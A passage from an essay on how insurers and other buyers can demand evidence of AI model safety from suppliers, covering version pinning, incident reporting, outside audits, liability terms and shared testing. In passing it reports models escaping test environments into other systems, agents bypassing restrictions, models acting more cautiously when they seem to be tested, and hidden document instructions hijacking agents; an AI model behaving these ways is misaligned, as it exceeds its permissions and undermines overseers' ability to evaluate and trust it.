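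A dated name doesn't keep everything that affects the answers the same. In August 2025, bugs in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks, although the models hadn't changed. A supplier can also adjust the safety filter around a pinned model, and with Claude Fable 5 the filter determined which model wrote the answer. The insurer should also ask for notice of changes to filters, default settings and serving software, and ask the supplier to run the old and new versions side by side for a while so that engineers can compare them on the same cases.

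Vendors usually give five months' notice before retiring a model, which is short for a large customer. If an engineer needs two weeks to adapt and retest each workflow, 40 workflows take 80 weeks of work, and four engineers would need nearly all of the notice period. With a year's notice, two engineers could do the same work.

Serving old versions ties up hardware for the few customers who still use them. The supplier could charge for longer support, as Microsoft does for security updates to old versions of Windows. Pinning a version can also keep a dangerous fault in use. A contract could allow urgent safety fixes at any time, as long as the supplier tells customers within days.

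### Incidents and tests of harmful behaviour

A supplier handles far more requests than any one customer, so it can find harms that a trial would miss. The insurer could ask the supplier for a record of each incident in which the model exposed data or exceeded its permissions, and for the results of its tests for hacking, deception and similar behaviour.

Suppliers have published some of this. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to regulators, and GSA's clause makes contractors report weakened safeguards to the government. Neither rule gives private insurers a right to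 see the reports.

Reporting incidents takes a supplier little extra work once it has investigated them, but it can drive customers to a rival that looks less carefully. Buyers could reduce this problem by asking how many runs each supplier checked. Suppose supplier A checks a million agent runs and reports three break-outs, while supplier B checks 100,000 and reports one. A's rate is three per million runs and B's is ten. One incident is too few to show that B's agents are worse, but A no longer looks worse just because it checked more.

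A model may also behave better in its supplier's own tests than in use. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

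Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Buyers could at least provide the samples from their everyday use, since an insurer's ordinary requests, for example, aren't tests.

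### An outside audit

A SOC 2 report covers how a supplier protects data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a much broader audit for developers whose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would see confidential material, including training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would check the company's claims about four kinds of risk:

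- deliberate misuse, such as hacking;
- unintended behaviour by the model;
- theft of models or users' data;
- social harms, such as addiction.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly judge one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The group thinks the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Some of its members work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, so they might benefit if companies adopted the idea.

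On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the same date each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

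Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Mascellino reports that these controls should detect risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and keep models from accessing systems in unintended ways. An insurer could learn from the audit whether its supplier would notice an agent bypassing a restriction, which matters if the insurer lets agents change claims. It would learn almost nothing about whether the model invents policy exclusions.

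The insurer may not see the findings, because under the accord the auditors report to a committee of the AI company's board, and none of the five dated commitments involves customers. The insurer could ask for a summary when it next renews its contract. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six companies in the accord, and neither are the Chinese developers of many open-weight models, so a company that buys any of these companies' models would need to ask separately.

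The accord doesn't specify who may audit or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might even judge controls it had helped to design. She advises companies choosing AI suppliers to ask who did the audit, how well qualified they were, and which safeguards they covered or skipped. Schellman sells such audits, so stricter rules could bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

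An audit's date and the model version it covered matter as much as the auditor's name. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want its conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change. An insurer that upgrades its model every few months would need to know whether the last audit still applied.

Critics doubt that auditors can stay independent when the supplier pays and hosts them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have about as much access as the companies' own risk teams, and the right to publish. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary passages, but not a finding just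 for being unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, companies to be prevented from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of US public companies. These measures would not eliminate conflicts of interest, but a flawed audit by someone who has seen the internal records is better evidence than the supplier's own summary.

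Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year, so a $10 million audit would cost less than 0.02% of sales. Qualified people are scarcer, since an audit team needs, in Chiodo's view, somebody to match each role on the development team.

### Prompts, logs and test sets that can move

The insurer could ask for the right to export its prompts, past conversations, usage logs and staff permissions in a format that other software can read. This would make it cheaper to change vendors if a test found faults in the model, though the export right would not help find them.

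M-25-22 requires US agencies to write similar rights into their contracts. In the EU, the Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. The Act probably covers many AI services that companies buy through a cloud. Anthropic's new arrangement for misuse monitoring also helps, because the logs can stay in the customer's own account.

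Exported prompts may not work well with another model, but the insurer can run the same test cases on any model. If a test set like Tursio's cut the cost of moving each workflow from $20,000 to $8,000, moving all 40 would cost $320,000. A rival that saved the insurer $600,000 a year would cover that cost in about six months. The insurer should therefore store its test cases and grades on its own systems from the start, which it can do without anyone's agreement.

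### Making the supplier pay for failures

Suppliers usually cap their liability at about a year's fees. The insurer could instead ask for a fixed payment, say $500, each time the model puts one customer's details in another's letter. If the insurer sends 50,000 letters a day and the model makes this mistake in one of every 10,000, the supplier would owe about $910,000 a year.

The supplier would add that risk to its price, so the insurer would still pay for much of it. But a supplier that expected one such mistake in 100,000 letters would need to add only about $91,000, so the insurer could compare the two quotes to learn something about a harm that its own trial is too small to measure. Neither supplier would have to disclose its tests, and each would have a reason to make fewer mistakes.

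The supplier would probably reply that the fault may lie in the insurer's prompt or search tool, and that an insurer compensated in full might stop checking letters. The contract could split each loss between the two companies and require logs complete enough to rerun the faulty request with the same inputs. But a supplier with plenty of customers could refuse these terms.

Requiring insurance could also give buyers some evidence of an AI product's reliability, because an insurer has to estimate how often the product will fail and can charge more for a riskier one. The voice AI company ElevenLabs credits a certificate called AIUC-1 with allowing "leading insurers" to cover its agents, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Insurance rewards safety only if safer products get lower premiums.

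Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to do so, and to require the leading developers they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

### Why one buyer rarely gets these

An evaluation is expensive to run, but copying its results costs little. Suppose it takes 30,000 letters to find out whether a model discloses customers' details as often as once in 10,000 letters. At five minutes a letter and $40 an hour, checking them would cost $100,000. If the answer is worth $10,000 to each of 40 insurers, no single insurer will pay for the evaluation, although it would be worth $400,000 to them together.

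In general, an evaluation that costs *K* and is worth *b* to each of *N* buyers benefits them as a group if

*Nb* > *K*

but a buyer acting alone will pay for it only if *b* > *K*. If the 40 insurers agree to split the bill at $2,500 each, any one of them can still drop out, wait for the result and save its share. This is another free-rider problem.

Sharing results only with members gives buyers a reason to join, but fewer buyers benefit and the supplier has less to fear from a bad result. Contracts can also prevent buyers from sharing results. Oracle's database licences long barred customers from publishing performance tests without permission, so buyers have reason to check their AI contracts for a similar clause.

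The other obstacle is the buyer's size. An insurer that spends $2 million a year provides about one dollar in 33,000 of Anthropic's revenue. Menlo's latest estimate is that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of company spending on model APIs, so threatening to leave one mostly means threatening to move to the other. A supplier has little reason to write special terms for one such customer, although it might change its standard terms if enough customers ask for the same change.

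### Testing and bargaining together

Sharing cases makes private tests cheaper. If ten insurers each contributed 80 claims, they would have 800, about enough to detect a three-point gap between two models. Each would spend about $530 on grading instead of $5,200. The insurers would have to remove policyholders' details before sharing the claims. The result would reflect the average insurer's letters, so a company with unusual policies would still need cases of its own.

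MedHELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, is a partial example from medicine. Twenty-nine clinicians helped define its 121 tasks, and some of the test data comes from records Stanford keeps private. Hospitals can use it to compare models on work closer to their own than a general leaderboard covers, though it isn't clear how many do so. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* proposes rankings for financial services, but each bank would still have to test models on its own cases.

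European banks and insurers audit cloud companies together through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse, the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, started in 2017. Its members have audited Microsoft and other large cloud companies. EU law requires financial firms to secure audit rights over suppliers of critical services and allows them to pool their audits. The same approach could work for AI models that insurers depend on. Competition law usually allows buyers to share test results, but it may prohibit them from agreeing to boycott a supplier.

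Less formal pressure succeeded against Anthropic's data rule because many customers objected to the same written term at once and could use another model in the meantime.

A common standard lets one test serve many buyers. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions in a document that make an agent act without permission. It has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, and testers run thousands of simulated attacks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months between annual audits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs SOC 2, announced in October 2026 that it would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the institute's claim that this is the first comprehensive independent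 review of business risk from AI.

Several companies now hold the certificate. The audit software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certification in May, and the accounting software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These companies sell agents and applications, so their certificates are more useful to someone buying finished software than to someone choosing between Claude and GPT.

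*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, criticizes the standard for not defining "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide which product to certify, and for letting the vendor pick its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies whose customers paid for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC itself carries.

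Two certified companies, ElevenLabs and UiPath, also contributed to the standard. ElevenLabs says one of its customers got its certificate in four weeks. That speed doesn't make the tests weak, but 3,000 simulations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000 on that kind of test. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

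Open letters have the least evidence of results. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, published one in which he told software suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out features and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work. It drew wide attention, but no major supplier seems to have said that it changed its terms because of the letter. The letter was also about the security of online software in general, not how AI models behave. A supplier faces no penalty for ignoring a letter from one bank, even a bank with JPMorgan's budget.

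### Which demands protect outsiders

A hacker's victim or a stranger whose address appears in a claims letter gains from only some of these demands.

| Demand | Effect on safety towards outsiders |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests, all variants reported | None, unless the tests cover misuse |
| Time for a private test | Little, since buyers test their own work |
| Version pinning | Mixed, because old versions may keep weak safeguards |
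| Incidents and harmful-behaviour tests | Strong, if suppliers report how hard they looked |
| Outside audit | Strong, if the audit covers misuse and break-ins |
| Portable prompts, logs and tests | Indirect, by making it easier to leave a careless supplier |
| Liability or insurance | Covers outsiders whom the buyer's own use harms, but not victims of other customers |

The two strongest demands are also cheap for each buyer. If Anthropic passed the cost of a $10 million audit on to its customers in proportion to their spending, the insurer's share would be about $300 a year. An insurer that bore only 2% of the harm would recover that cost if the audit prevented $15,000 of harm a year. Its own losses would then be reason enough to ask for the report, and it could add the question to the security questionnaire it already sends.

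Fixing what an audit finds may burden buyers more than the audit itself. If an auditor concluded that a supplier needed stricter filters or longer records of what users do, customers would face delays, refusals and less privacy. Many of them declined to use Fable 5 because of a rule of that kind.
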